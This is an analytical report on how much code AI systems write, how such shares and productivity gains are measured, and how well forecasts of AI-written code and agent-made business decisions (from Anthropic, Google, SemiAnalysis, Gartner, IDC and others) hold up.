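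Estimates of Anthropic's productivity gain also differ widely. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

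Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 times for "serial labor acceleration", which is roughly how much faster staff would have to work without AI to have the same effect. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model later estimated their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

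| What changed at Anthropic | Estimated multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 |
| Staff's own estimate of output with AI compared with none, March 2026 | 4 |
| Staff's own estimate with the most capable internal model, later in 2026 | 12 |
| Redwood Research's guess at the acceleration of labour | 1.55 |
| METR's estimate of the pace of benchmark progress compared with before October 2025 | 1.9 |

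Some of these could be right at the same time. Progress on benchmarks depends on computing power and experiments as well as staff, so a company could double its pace of progress while its engineers got more than twice as much done. Still, the range is a good reason not to convert a share of code or a count of lines into an amount of work.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, has modelled how an eightfold increase in code could come with a much smaller gain in useful work. Suppose engineers spend half their time coding and the other half on planning, discussion and similar tasks, and every line of code needs a fixed amount of this other work. If coding took no time, they could do twice as much of the other work, and so produce at most twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore means they do less other work per line, perhaps because much of the additional code is simple or matters less. Others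 at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

### Why AI's code need not replace people's code

A company can report that AI writes 90% of its code even if its people write as much as they did before. Suppose a team wrote 1,000 lines a week before it had agents. If the team still writes 1,000 lines and its agents write another 9,000, AI's share is 90%.

| | Lines by people | Lines by AI | Total | AI-written share |
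|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |
| AI replaces people's code | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 90% |
| AI's code is all additional | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 90% |

If all of the AI's code is additional, people write as much as ever and the team has ten times as much code to review. More generally, when people's output stays constant:

total lines = lines by people / (1 − AI-written share)

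If engineers keep writing 1,000 lines themselves, a rise in the AI share from 50% to 75% doubles the total from 2,000 lines to 4,000, and a rise from 90% to 95% doubles it from 10,000 to 20,000. Google's move from 50% to 75% could mean that its new code doubled while its engineers wrote as much as before, or that the total stayed the same while its engineers wrote half as much.

Anthropic published both the share of its code that Claude writes and the change in volume. If the typical engineer merges eight times as many lines as in 2024, and Claude writes 80% of them, Claude's part is roughly 6.4 times the engineer's entire 2024 output, so most of it cannot be replacing code that people used to write. The other 20% comes to 1.6 times the 2024 output, but it includes auto-generated lines and code by Claude that the company failed to attribute, so it doesn't show that engineers type more than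 they used to. One Anthropic employee reported not having written any code for about five months.

Some of the additional code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude delivered over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic says this work wouldn't have happened without Claude, so counting the four years as labour saved would be misleading.

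Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026) extends the argument to software in general. People may be writing about as many lines as a year earlier while AI writes many times more, much of it for apps and services that would not otherwise exist. The article cites GitHub's chief operating officer, who counted 1 billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week in spring 2026, a pace of about 14 billion a year. The count does not show how much people wrote, and agents that commit often inflate it, but the surge suggests that a lot of AI's output adds to what people write. The small rise in commits that Daniotti and colleagues found up to 2024 looks more like AI replacing human-written code.

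Epoch AI tried to measure the effort behind pull requests from 41 core contributors to the public repository for OpenAI's Codex, merged from April 2025 to June 2026. Three AI models read each request's description and a sample of its changes, then estimated how many hours an experienced engineer would need to produce the same result without AI. Epoch took the median of the three estimates, spread those hours evenly over the days the contributor had worked on the request, and added up each person's hours for each day.

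The share of these working days containing work that would take a person at least 24 hours unassisted rose from 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 8.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The share containing at least 12 hours' worth rose from 7.1% to 25.1% over the same period. The third quarter of 2025 is a better starting point than the second because the data cover 422 working days in that quarter, compared with only 101 in the second, when the 24-hour share was 2.0%, or about two days.

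The estimated trend is more convincing than the estimated hours. The three models' estimates ranked the pull requests by size in largely the same order, but for the median request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the true number of hours were twice the estimate, the total would exceed 24 hours on about 25% of days in the latest quarter, instead of 8.2%. Epoch repeated the estimates for 20 requests with more thorough methods and got similar results, but it had no record of how long the work would take a person. Contributors to a coding agent are also likely to use such agents more than most programmers do. Epoch treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved because, without AI, the engineers would have built less or built something different.

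More coding also doesn't bring an equal increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. At the top of that range, activity was 2.8 times its former level and releases 1.3 times, so each release involved about twice as much coding activity as before.

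## How is the future share of AI-written code forecast, and how have the forecasts done?

The best-known forecasts of the share of code written by AI have come true late or not at all. Anthropic's chief executive predicted a 90% share, which the company reported a year after his deadline, and a widely quoted forecast for Claude Code will probably fail at the end of 2026. Developers expected slower growth, and their forecasts look more accurate, though perhaps a little low. Few of these forecasts stated exactly what they counted, so people still argue over whether some of them came true.

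### Extending a trend

The simplest method is to assume that past growth continues. The number of commits can keep doubling for years, but a share can't exceed 100%, so this method soon gives impossible forecasts. Google's reported share of new code generated by AI was 25% in October 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. If it kept rising by 25 points about every six months, it would reach 100% by October 2026 and 125% six months later. Assuming a constant growth rate gives an impossible figure even sooner. The share grew by half between autumn and April, and growing by half again would take it to 112.5%.

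Forecasters therefore often fit an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a ceiling. This is plausible for a new tool. Few people use it at first, and the last code to be handed over is the code that people are least willing or able to delegate. In the most common S-curve, the logistic curve, the share p follows a straight line once it is converted like this:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + k × t

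Here t is time, a sets the starting level and k sets the pace. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds, the ratio of AI-written code to all other code. If AI writes 75% of the code, the odds are 3. A straight line in this formula means that the odds grow by the same factor over equal periods.

Google's odds tripled twice, from 1/3 to 1 in about 12 months and then to 3 in about six months. Another tripling would bring them to 9, which is a share of 90%.

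| Assumption | Google's share in October 2026 | Date it reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Another 25 points every six months | 100% | August 2026 |
| S-curve at the recent pace | 90% | October 2026 |
| S-curve at the earlier pace | 84% | April 2027 |

Three points are too few to show which curve is right, especially since Google may have changed its definition between them. If the share under the 2025 definition was really 65% in April 2026, the S-curve would not reach 90% until about July 2027. The ceiling could also be lower than 100%, and if it were 85%, the share would never reach 90%.

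Google does not seem to have published a newer figure for its share of AI-written code. According to *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, The Free Press Journal's account of parent company Alphabet's third-quarter earnings call, teams working on Chrome, Ads and Search shipped 35% more code with 30% fewer errors using the model Gemini 4 Argon. The article doesn't include the share of code written by AI.

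Anthropic offers a better test because it has published a later figure. The AI-written share of its code was in the low single digits in February 2025 (say 3%) and just over 80% in May 2026. An S-curve through those two points gives about 94% for September 2026, and a straight line gives 100%. The prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing puts the actual figure at over 90%, which fits the S-curve.

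That agreement may be partly luck. In May the company counted lines merged to production. For September it counted "contributions", which the prospectus does not define, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). The volume figures also suggest that the counting method changed. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024, but average volume per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to the prospectus. Some of that jump could be real, since the company's own use of Claude, valued at customer prices, rose more than 250-fold between January and September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

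### Will Claude Code write 20% of public commits?

On 5 February 2026, O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos estimated in *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* that Claude Code was writing 4% of public commits on GitHub. They work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of the AI industry. "At the current trajectory", they expected Claude Code to account for "20%+ of all daily commits by the end of 2026".

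The forecast by O'Laughlin and colleagues was less bold than it sounded, because they had already allowed for a sharp slowdown in growth. Anthropic cited the 4% share as double that of the month before, according to Amplifying's *Claude Code*. If the share had kept doubling every month, it would have passed 100% by July.

An independent count soon gave similar values. AI Focus' *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) found 180,000 Claude Code commits among 27.7 million public commits in the week of 29 September 2025 (about 0.7%), and 2.6 million among 57.8 million in the week of 16 March 2026 (4.5%). An S-curve through those two points passes 20% in early August 2026 and reaches almost 60% by the end of the year. However, the March share was only half a point above the SemiAnalysis estimate from six weeks earlier, whereas monthly doubling would have raised it to about 11%.

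Amplifying has counted Claude Code's signed commits since then, but it doesn't publish the total number of public commits. The last column below is therefore an estimate based on everyone else still making as many commits as in March, about 55.2 million a week.

| Period | Signed Claude Code commits per week | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Week of 16 March (AI Focus) | 2.6 million | 4.5% |
| Week to 25 October (Amplifying) | 11.5 million | 17% |
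| Week to 8 November (Amplifying) | 3.2 million | 5.5% |
| Late November (Amplifying) | 3.8 million | 6.4% |

The October value comes from Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, which seems to list 11.5 million commits for that week. This figure is hard to reconcile with the other counts. Amplifying calls the 3.2 million an exact count and reports that it was 5.3% higher than the week before, so a drop from 11.5 million would have had to happen within a single week. Amplifying's running total for Claude Code rose from about 105 million at the end of August to 187 million at the end of November, which implies an average of about 6.2 million a week, or about 10% of public commits. But Amplifying warns in its *Methodology* that such all-time totals vary from one measurement to the next.

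The forecast will very likely fail, since even the highest of these counts falls short of 20%. The estimated shares are probably too high, because total public commits doubled in the half-year before March and have presumably kept growing. GitHub's chief operating officer said this spring that he expected growth to speed up, according to Daring Fireball. Even if everyone else's commits had stayed flat, Claude Code would need about 13.8 million signed commits a week to reach 20%, more than three times the late-November count.

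The forecast is much closer to being right for pull requests. Claude Code's mark was on 16.9% of the recent public pull requests in Amplifying's late-November samples, and on 20.7% of 3,652 in four samples up to 8 November. Its share of commits is probably lower partly because squash merges can delete the agent's mark from the commits while the pull request's description keeps it. Someone who remembered the forecast as "20% of GitHub" could claim that it had come true, but O'Laughlin and colleagues wrote "commits". Even for pull requests, the result would depend on the sample date. The share for all agents in Amplifying's samples was 21% in August, 32.5% in late September and 17.8% in late November.

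AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) extended a similar trend. In a set of a million repositories that it describes as critical open-source software, the share of pull requests with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. AI World calculated that at that pace agents would write more pull requests than people within a year, though it called this seemingly unrealistic. An S-curve through the two points also reaches 50% within a year, in about February 2027, but a straight line doesn't get there until 2029. When the share is this low, the forecast depends more on the choice of curve than on the data. Such a trend can also stop quickly. The marker count for the most-used packages, for example, rose steeply until spring 2026 and then barely moved.

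### Amodei's 90% and other executives' predictions

Dario Amodei made the best-known prediction in an interview on 10 March 2025, published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Speaking of a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", he said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He was more cautious about the twelve-month outlook, saying AI "may" by then be writing "essentially all of the code". He expected that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure.

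The deadline for the 90% forecast was therefore 10 September 2025 at the latest. Amodei did not say whose code he meant or how to count it. Fortune (2025) took him to mean all code, and a photo caption in the same article changed the "may" in his second statement to "will". Whether the forecast came true on time depends on which code it covers.

| Code covered | AI's share in autumn 2025 | True on time? |
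|---|---|---|
| All software | 22% to 42% in surveys of developers | No |
| Merged code at Anthropic | About 50%, by Greenblatt's estimate | No |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% | Perhaps |
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | About 90% | Yes |

The first row uses the natural reading of "the code", and on that reading the prediction failed badly. Amodei has defended the prediction by pointing to Anthropic and some of the companies it works with. Others have proposed narrower readings too. For example, the head of an AI startup told The Information that he wouldn't be surprised if AI wrote or first drafted 90% of front-end code, which produces the part of a website or app that users see.

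Greenblatt, at Redwood Research, tried to score Amodei's prediction fairly. He read "three to six months" as a best guess of about four and a half months, which would imply a roughly 65% chance that AI would write 90% of code within six months. For Anthropic alone, he expected reaching 90% to take nine to 15 months, until June 2026 at the latest. He guessed that his forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit. One bit means giving twice the probability to what actually happened, for example 70% instead of 35%.

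Even Greenblatt may have been slightly too optimistic. Anthropic's conservative count was still just over 80% in May 2026, 14 months after the interview. The prospectus's figure of "over 90%" is for September, 18 months after the interview and a year after the deadline. A year's delay would be modest for most technology forecasts, but it is long for one of three to six months.

Individual engineers reached the forecast levels sooner. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced on 27 December, Boris Cherny, the Anthropic engineer who created Claude Code, wrote that he had landed 259 pull requests in thirty days, with 40,000 lines added, and that Claude Code had written every line. His work met even Amodei's forecast of "essentially all". Anthropic as a whole did not reach that level, but Amodei said only that it "may" happen, so the result doesn't prove him wrong.

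Amodei later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the underlying technology had advanced about as fast as he expected, but that he wasn't sure he would have predicted the specific direction of code.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made a longer-term prediction that AI could generate 95% of code within five years, according to *Sundar Pichai Reveals AI Now Generates 75% Of Google's New Code*, an April 2026 NDTV article. The five years end by spring 2031 at the latest. It is too early to judge the prediction, and the word "could" would again make it hard to call wrong.

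These executives are making predictions about the use of products their companies sell, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and Microsoft's coding assistant Copilot. Greenblatt points out that Amodei gains if people believe both that his prediction came true and that AI is progressing fast. Executives can also help their predictions come true by telling their engineers to use the company's tools as much as possible. These incentives don't make their numbers false, and they see internal data that outsiders don't. Greenblatt gives much more weight to precise statements in official documents than to remarks in interviews. Companies can face legal action over false statements in a prospectus, so it should also be more reliable than an interview. Even so, Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics, Infobae reports.

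### What developers expect

Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 developers around the world online in October 2025 (*State of Code Developer Survey report*, 2026). It asked what percentage of their committed code AI tools had generated or "significantly assisted" in past years, and what percentage they expected in future years. The 979 who answered this question estimated an average of 42% for 2025 and expected 65% by 2027.

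| Year | Developers' average answer | S-curve at the pace of 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6% (from memory) | |
| 2024 | 19% (from memory) | |
| 2025 | 42% | |
| 2026 | 55% (expected) | 69% |
| 2027 | 65% (expected) | 87% |

The developers expected growth to slow abruptly. By their own account, the odds that code was written by AI had roughly tripled in the year to 2025, but they expected those odds to rise by only about 70% in the next year and 50% in the year after. They may have had a good sense of which parts of their work AI could not take over, or they may have underestimated rapid growth, as people tend to do. A survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

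Sonar (2026) said in a press release that AI "accounts for 42% of all committed code", but its survey question also counted code that AI only helped with, and the figure covers only people who had used AI at work in the past year. O'Laughlin and colleagues report that 84% of developers in a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, used AI. If the other 16% write as much code per person as AI users, Sonar's figure falls to about 35% for all developers. Sonar also has an interest in a high number, because companies with more AI-written code may buy more tools to check it.

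The 55% that Sonar's 2025 respondents expected for 2026 looks reasonable so far, and perhaps low. DX's survey average had already reached 52.7% in the second quarter of 2026, even though DX excludes code that people substantially rewrote. The two samples differ, so this is only a rough check. Sonar could check the forecast properly by asking similar developers the same question again, which would give its 2025 respondents a better-documented track record than any of the executives have.

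### Forecasting platforms and the length of tasks

Expert panels, such as those of the Forecasting Research Institute, and public platforms such as Metaculus put one precisely worded question to many people and combine the answers. This could avoid many of the problems with executives' predictions, because the wording and deadline are set in advance. However, even the closest Metaculus questions are not about the share of code written by AI.

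Metaculus' *What percentage of developers will agree with the statement* (2025) asked how many developers would agree that AI will eventually replace them completely. The median forecast was 15.3%, from only four people. ilia.zaharov's *What percentage of developers in 2025 will have a concern* (2025) asked how many would worry that AI reduces the demand for programmers, and eight forecasters arrived at 77.1%. Both questions are about developers' opinions, so neither result can be converted into a share of code, and combining so few forecasts adds little.

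A more popular question, Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021), is about what AI can do. Its 139 forecasters gave a median of 2027 for an AI that solves over 80% of competition-level coding problems on its first try, and the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 2025 to 2029. Competition problems are short and self-contained, and their answers are easy to test, which is not true of much professional programming.

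METR's time horizon is a more useful measure of capability. It is the length of task at which an AI model succeeds half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person rather than how long the agent runs. O'Laughlin and colleagues cite METR's finding that this length doubles every four to seven months, and they link it to the work companies could delegate. With a horizon of 30 minutes, an agent can complete snippets of code; at 4.8 hours, it can restructure a module; and at several days, it could automate an entire audit.

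Unlike a trend line, this approach gives a forecaster a reason to expect growth. Suppose tasks of up to one hour produce 50% of a team's code, tasks of one to eight hours produce 40%, and longer tasks produce 10%. An agent's horizon would take three doublings, or 12 to 21 months, to grow from one hour to eight. The share of code from tasks within that horizon would then rise from 50% to 90%. Growth could slow after that, because the last 10% might come from tasks that take weeks.

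The result is a forecast of the share a team could delegate, which can be quite different from the share it does delegate. By definition, an agent fails half of the tasks that are as long as its horizon. A team might accept that if failures are easy to spot, or it might wait until the agent succeeds 99% of the time. Many developers had not adopted agents when O'Laughlin and colleagues wrote. In the Stack Overflow survey, only 31% used them, compared with the 84% who used some form of AI.

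Capability also can't explain why the share differs so much between groups with access to the same agents. In October 2026, the marked share of public pull requests was more than twice as high in Swift as in Vue. Habits, project rules and the kind of software people build in each probably contribute to the gap, though agents may also be somewhat better at one than the other.

Developers also delegate work that AI doesn't do especially well. In Sonar's survey, 72% said their team or company used AI to restructure or optimise existing code, but only 43% of those users rated it very or extremely effective. Only 28% of developers who used agents let them fix security vulnerabilities, where a mistake could be serious. So the share of work people delegate can be higher or lower than AI's capability would suggest, depending on the kind of work.

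### What a forecast must specify

For a forecast to be resolvable, two people who disagree about AI must be able to look at the same data on the agreed date and reach the same verdict. Amodei's prediction failed this test because "the code" had no definition. The SemiAnalysis forecast does much better, with a named tool, a unit, a threshold and a deadline, but its authors did not say who would count the commits, or whether one day above 20% would be enough. A complete version might read:

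> There is a 30% probability that at least 20% of commits to public GitHub repositories in the week of 7 June 2027, excluding merge commits, will name Claude Code as author or co-author.

The 30% is only an example, but a forecast needs some probability. A forecaster who just says "may" can never be wrong, and one who just says "will" looks equally confident about everything. When forecasters give probabilities, others can score a series of forecasts and see whether events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

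The forecaster should also name the data source and publish the search that will find the commits. Counts of Claude Code's weekly commits ranged from 3.2 million to 11.5 million within a few weeks, which shows how much the result depends on these choices. The forecaster should also set a rule for changes in how commits are marked, for example that the forecast is void if Anthropic switches the marker off by default. A forecast about a private company needs a list of the code that counts and someone with access to the company's records to report the result. Greenblatt's list for Anthropic covers code for the sort of work that employees do or might otherwise have done. It excludes synthetic training data, code that models produce during training, and probably one-off scripts.

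A forecast's unit has to match its purpose. A study by Robbes and colleagues, summarised in Amplifying's *Methodology*, examined 128,018 established GitHub projects and found that 22% to 29% of the active ones had adopted agents between January 2025 and February 2026. Around that time, Claude Code's share of public commits was 4%. A company that sells tools to software projects would want the share of projects using agents, while someone estimating how much code agents produce would want the share of commits.

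Planning for human review requires a forecast of the total amount of code as well as the AI-written share. Between September 2025 and March 2026, Claude Code's share of public commits rose about sevenfold while total public commits doubled, so the number of its commits rose about fourteenfold.

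## How do forecasters estimate how many business decisions agents will make?

Like a forecast for code, a forecast of delegated decisions needs both the total number of decisions and the share made by agents, but forecasters rarely publish the total. The most repeated figure comes from Gartner, which sells research and advice to companies that buy technology. Gartner expects AI agents to make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, but it doesn't explain in its public announcements how it reached that figure or what it counts as a decision. Other forecasts sound similar but count organisations, agents or single actions. A company can make its own estimate, but rough assumptions for a firm with 1,000 office staff give anything from 500 to 60,000 delegated decisions a day.

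### Gartner's 15%

In an October 2024 list of technology trends for the coming year, Gartner (2024) predicted that "agentic AI" would autonomously make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, up from 0% in 2024. Gartner uses the term for systems that plan and act on their own to meet goals set by a user. The forecast reached a wide audience partly because software companies share Gartner's work. For example, Slack's *Gartner® Top Strategic Technology Trends for 2025* promotes a longer Gartner report on agentic AI published the same day as the forecast.

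Gartner (2025) repeated the forecast the following June, alongside a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees. Of these, 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agentic AI, 42% said conservatively, 8% said not at all, and the rest were waiting or unsure. The poll can't be the basis of the 15% forecast, because it was conducted in January 2025, three months after Gartner first published the forecast. It also measured investment, which doesn't show how many decisions the agents make. Gartner sells fuller reports to its clients, which may contain more of the reasoning.

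Neither announcement defines "decision", so a single refund could count as one decision or several. It is also unclear whether "work" includes what nurses and warehouse staff do, and whether "by 2028" means the start of that year or the end. These ambiguities make the forecast about as hard to score as Amodei's prediction about "the code".

Gartner can't have calculated its 15% forecast just by applying a growth rate to 0%, because zero multiplied by any growth rate is still zero. The S-curve formula doesn't work at zero either. The 2024 share was presumably a small number that rounds to zero, and the growth rate needed to reach 15% depends heavily on that number.

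| Share at the end of 2024 | Path to 15% at the end of 2028 | Share at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Straight line, 3.75 points a year | 7.5% |
| 0.4% | S-curve, odds grow 2.6-fold a year | 2.6% |
| 0.1% | S-curve, odds grow 3.6-fold a year | 1.3% |

If someone could measure the share at the end of 2026 and found 3%, it would be far below a straight-line path to the forecast but slightly above either S-curve.

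### What the 0% leaves out

Credit scorecards and other older software were already making many decisions in 2024, so a baseline of 0% makes sense only if Gartner excludes such systems. It seems to exclude them, since in the June 2025 announcement it accuses many vendors of "agent washing", meaning selling chatbots, assistants and robotic process automation as agents. Robotic process automation is software that repeats scripted steps, such as copying invoice data from one program into another. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agentic AI really did.

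This exclusion matters for oversight because an agent can take over a decision from a person or from older software. Suppose a scorecard decides 8,000 of a lender's 10,000 daily loan applications and employees decide the other 2,000.

| | Scorecard | Agents | Employees | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 8,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 0% |
| Agents take over from the scorecard | 6,500 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 15% |
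| Agents take over from employees | 8,000 | 1,500 | 500 | 15% |

Gartner's 15% would be right for this lender in both cases, but employees decide as many applications as before if the agents replace part of the scorecard, and only a quarter as many if the agents replace employees. If Gartner's total includes only decisions that people used to make, the agents' share in the last row is 75% (1,500 of 2,000).

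Gartner analyst Anushree Verma recommends agents where decisions are needed and ordinary automation for routine workflows. A company that follows her advice might automate thousands of small approvals with fixed rules, and none of them would count toward the 15%.

Gartner (2025) also published a much higher figure, predicting at a conference in Sydney in June 2025 that AI agents would augment or automate 50% of business decisions by 2027. TechTarget takes this to include decisions that agents only assist with, and adds that agents were not yet reliable enough to act fully autonomously. If an agent drafts the reply to a complaint and an employee edits it, the decision would therefore count towards the 50% but not the 15%. Both forecasts could be right. If agents were involved in half of all decisions in 2028 and made 15% alone, people would make another 35% with an agent's help. Quoting the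 50% as the share that agents will decide by themselves would overstate Gartner's estimate more than threefold.

### How good is Gartner's record?

According to IT-Online, Gartner recommends the 50% forecast and others from the same list as "strategic assumptions" for planning over the next two to three years. In the small print of *Recession Planning in One Hour and Other Actions to Navigate Economic Turbulence*, Gartner says its research publications are opinions that readers should not take as statements of fact. A company can usefully plan for something unlikely, such as a fire, but Gartner attaches no probability to the 15% figure, so a reader can't tell whether it is a best guess or a scenario worth preparing for.

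In 2016 Gartner's chief of research, Daryl Plummer, put the accuracy of its predictions at 78%, based on results from earlier years, according to CMO's *Gartner’s 10 strategic predictions for 2017….and beyond*. The article doesn't explain how Gartner scored them, and two of the ten new predictions Plummer presented that day show how much the scoring rules could matter. One was that 100 million consumers would shop in virtual reality by 2020. That looks wrong if shoppers had to wear a headset, but may not be if phone apps count, and Plummer's own starting point was the phone game Pokémon Go. Another was that one in five "activities" would involve at least one of seven large technology companies by 2021. Scoring that would require counting everything people do, which is even harder than counting their decisions.

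Independent checks of forecasters' accuracy are scarce. In an older post, *Tech Predictions Accuracy Challenge*, Nucleus Research complains that it has never seen a track record from its rivals Gartner, IDC or Forrester. Nucleus claims 94.2% accuracy for 120 predictions of its own, but it has an interest in the result and seems to have done the scoring itself. Forrester now reviews its predictions every year. *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* covers only some of the hits and misses, so it can't give an accuracy rate, but it does show how the firm judges itself. Morley, a technology buyer, told Tech Monitor that he would gladly subscribe to an independent review of the big firms' predictions, which he finds "aspirational" and geared to companies with large budgets.

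The 15% forecast is best treated as an informed opinion from a firm that talks to many technology buyers. It may be roughly right, but it adds little to what a company could guess.

### A share of organisations is not a share of decisions

Several of Gartner's other forecasts count organisations rather than decisions. Gartner (2026) predicted in March that at least 80% of governments would use agents to automate routine decision-making by 2028. A government counts towards that figure however few decisions it delegates, so the forecast could be correct whether agents make a small or a large share of decisions. Suppose ten governments make the same number of routine decisions and eight of them use agents. If each of the eight delegates 1% of its decisions, agents make 0.8% of the total. If each delegates half, agents make 40%.

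The share of organisations using agents can also understate the share of decisions agents make. If only one organisation in a hundred uses agents, but it makes half of the group's decisions and delegates them all, agents make 50% of the decisions. Early on, though, the share of organisations is probably larger than the share of decisions, since most organisations start with a small trial.

Gartner cites a survey of 138 people in government organisations alongside this forecast, but the survey gives no count of decisions. It asked about matters such as obstacles to digital projects, where 41% named disconnected strategies and 31% named old systems. Gartner also expects 70% of government agencies to require explainable AI and a "human in the loop" by 2029 for all automated decisions that affect services to citizens. That may not mean a person checks every case, because Gartner describes people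 keeping authority over exceptions, appeals and high-risk cases, which could be a small part of the total.

Gartner makes a similar forecast for IT departments. It predicts that by 2030 half of organisations will use agents in IT operations with minimal human involvement, up from almost none in 2026, according to Infocom, a Greek technology site. The agents would do work such as making initial assessments of incidents, checking changes and carrying out repairs. In Gartner's survey of 272 managers in this field, 58% called moving from AI trials to regular use an important priority for the next 12 months. Departments can have that priority long before agents run their operations, and "minimal" involvement could mean one human check a day or a check on one in every ten repairs.

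The customer-service forecast is closer to a count of decisions. Gartner (2025) predicted in March of that year that agentic AI would resolve 80% of common customer-service issues without human intervention by 2029, cutting operational costs by 30%. It did not define "common". If common issues make up 60% of all issues, agents would resolve 48% of the total; if they make up 30%, agents would resolve 24%. The much smaller fall in costs suggests that Gartner expects either the remaining issues or the agents themselves to be expensive. Still, a manager can look up and judge each issue, so a company that knows how many it receives could use this forecast to estimate how many cases to check.

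Some Gartner forecasts measure processes or money instead of decisions. Gartner (2025) expects autonomous analytics platforms to fully run 20% of business processes by 2027. That is a larger share than the 15% forecast for decisions, and a year earlier, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable because one process, such as payroll, may involve thousands of decisions and another only a few. Gartner (2025) also predicts that 90% of buying between businesses, worth over $15 trillion, will go through AI agents by 2028. One $10 million order adds as much to that total as a million $10 orders, which involve far more decisions. An agent might also only compare suppliers and leave the purchase to a person.

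IT-Online reported a Gartner forecast that people, companies and governments will have created more than 10 billion autonomous agents by the end of 2030. Gartner worries that these agents will "clog public services" by finding benefits their users could claim and filing the applications. An agent might make anything from one claim a year to thousands of requests a day, so the number of agents is weak evidence of the number of decisions. If Gartner is right about the applications, agents will also increase the number of decisions that public offices have to make, whether or not those offices use agents themselves.

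### IDC's 217 billion actions a day

*Agent Adoption* (2025), from IDC, another large technology research firm, projects more than 1 billion active agents worldwide by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025, carrying out over 217 billion actions a day. IDC derives these figures from its Agent Economics Adoption and Delivery Model, which tracks several types of agent, from those built into business software to those a company builds for itself. IDC's public summary doesn't show the calculation, but the results allow some checks.

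Dividing the actions by the agents gives about 217 actions per agent per day, or one every six and a half minutes around the clock, which is plausible for software. IDC also projects that these agents will use 3.7 trillion "tokens/calls" a day, or about 17 per action. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, so 17 tokens would barely cover a sentence. An agent that handles an expense claim has to read much more than that. IDC may mostly mean calls, which are requests to a model or another program, but then the figure can't be compared with ordinary token counts.

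IDC's actions are probably closer to tool calls than to routine decisions. In the earlier refund example, one refund took twenty tool calls, four of which changed something. If every tool call counts as an action, 217 billion actions correspond to about 11 billion refunds. If only calls that change something count, they correspond to about 54 billion. Counting each action as a decision could therefore overstate the number of decisions twentyfold.

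IDC's forecasts also suggest that the number of agents is a poor guide to how much they do. IDC predicts that the use of agents in the world's 2,000 largest public companies will grow tenfold by 2027, while the number of tokens and calls they use will grow a thousandfold. Each agent would then account for a hundred times as many tokens and calls as before.

Estimates of the number of agents differ too. IDC's forecast of 1 billion agents in 2029 assumes 40-fold growth over four years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Another year at that rate would bring the total to about 2.5 billion in 2030, a quarter of Gartner's 10 billion. Gartner explicitly includes agents created by private individuals, which may explain much of the gap. IDC (2026) has since used a looser figure, "the billions" of agent deployments by 2029, and described most adoption by companies as early and uneven.

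IDC and Gartner both expect agents to take on approvals. *Preparing for the Agent Economy*, a set of IDC slides (Perilli, 2026), puts routine approvals in the category with the most delegation, above recommendations and customer support. Gartner (2026) expects workflows with many approvals and tight timing to change first, as over half of enterprises stop paying for AI that only assists and switch to platforms that commit to results. Neither firm gives a figure for how many approvals agents will handle.

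### Cancelled projects and companies that use agents widely

In the June 2025 announcement that repeated the 15%, Gartner also predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Verma said most projects at the time were early experiments driven mostly by hype.

The two forecasts don't contradict each other. If companies cancel 45 of 100 projects, and those 45 were small trials that handled 2% of the agents' decisions, 98% of the decisions remain. New projects can also replace the cancelled ones. But the reasons for cancelling matter for the 15% forecast. A company that ends a project because it can't control the risks may also hold back from similar projects, so a lack of workable oversight could limit how many decisions companies delegate.

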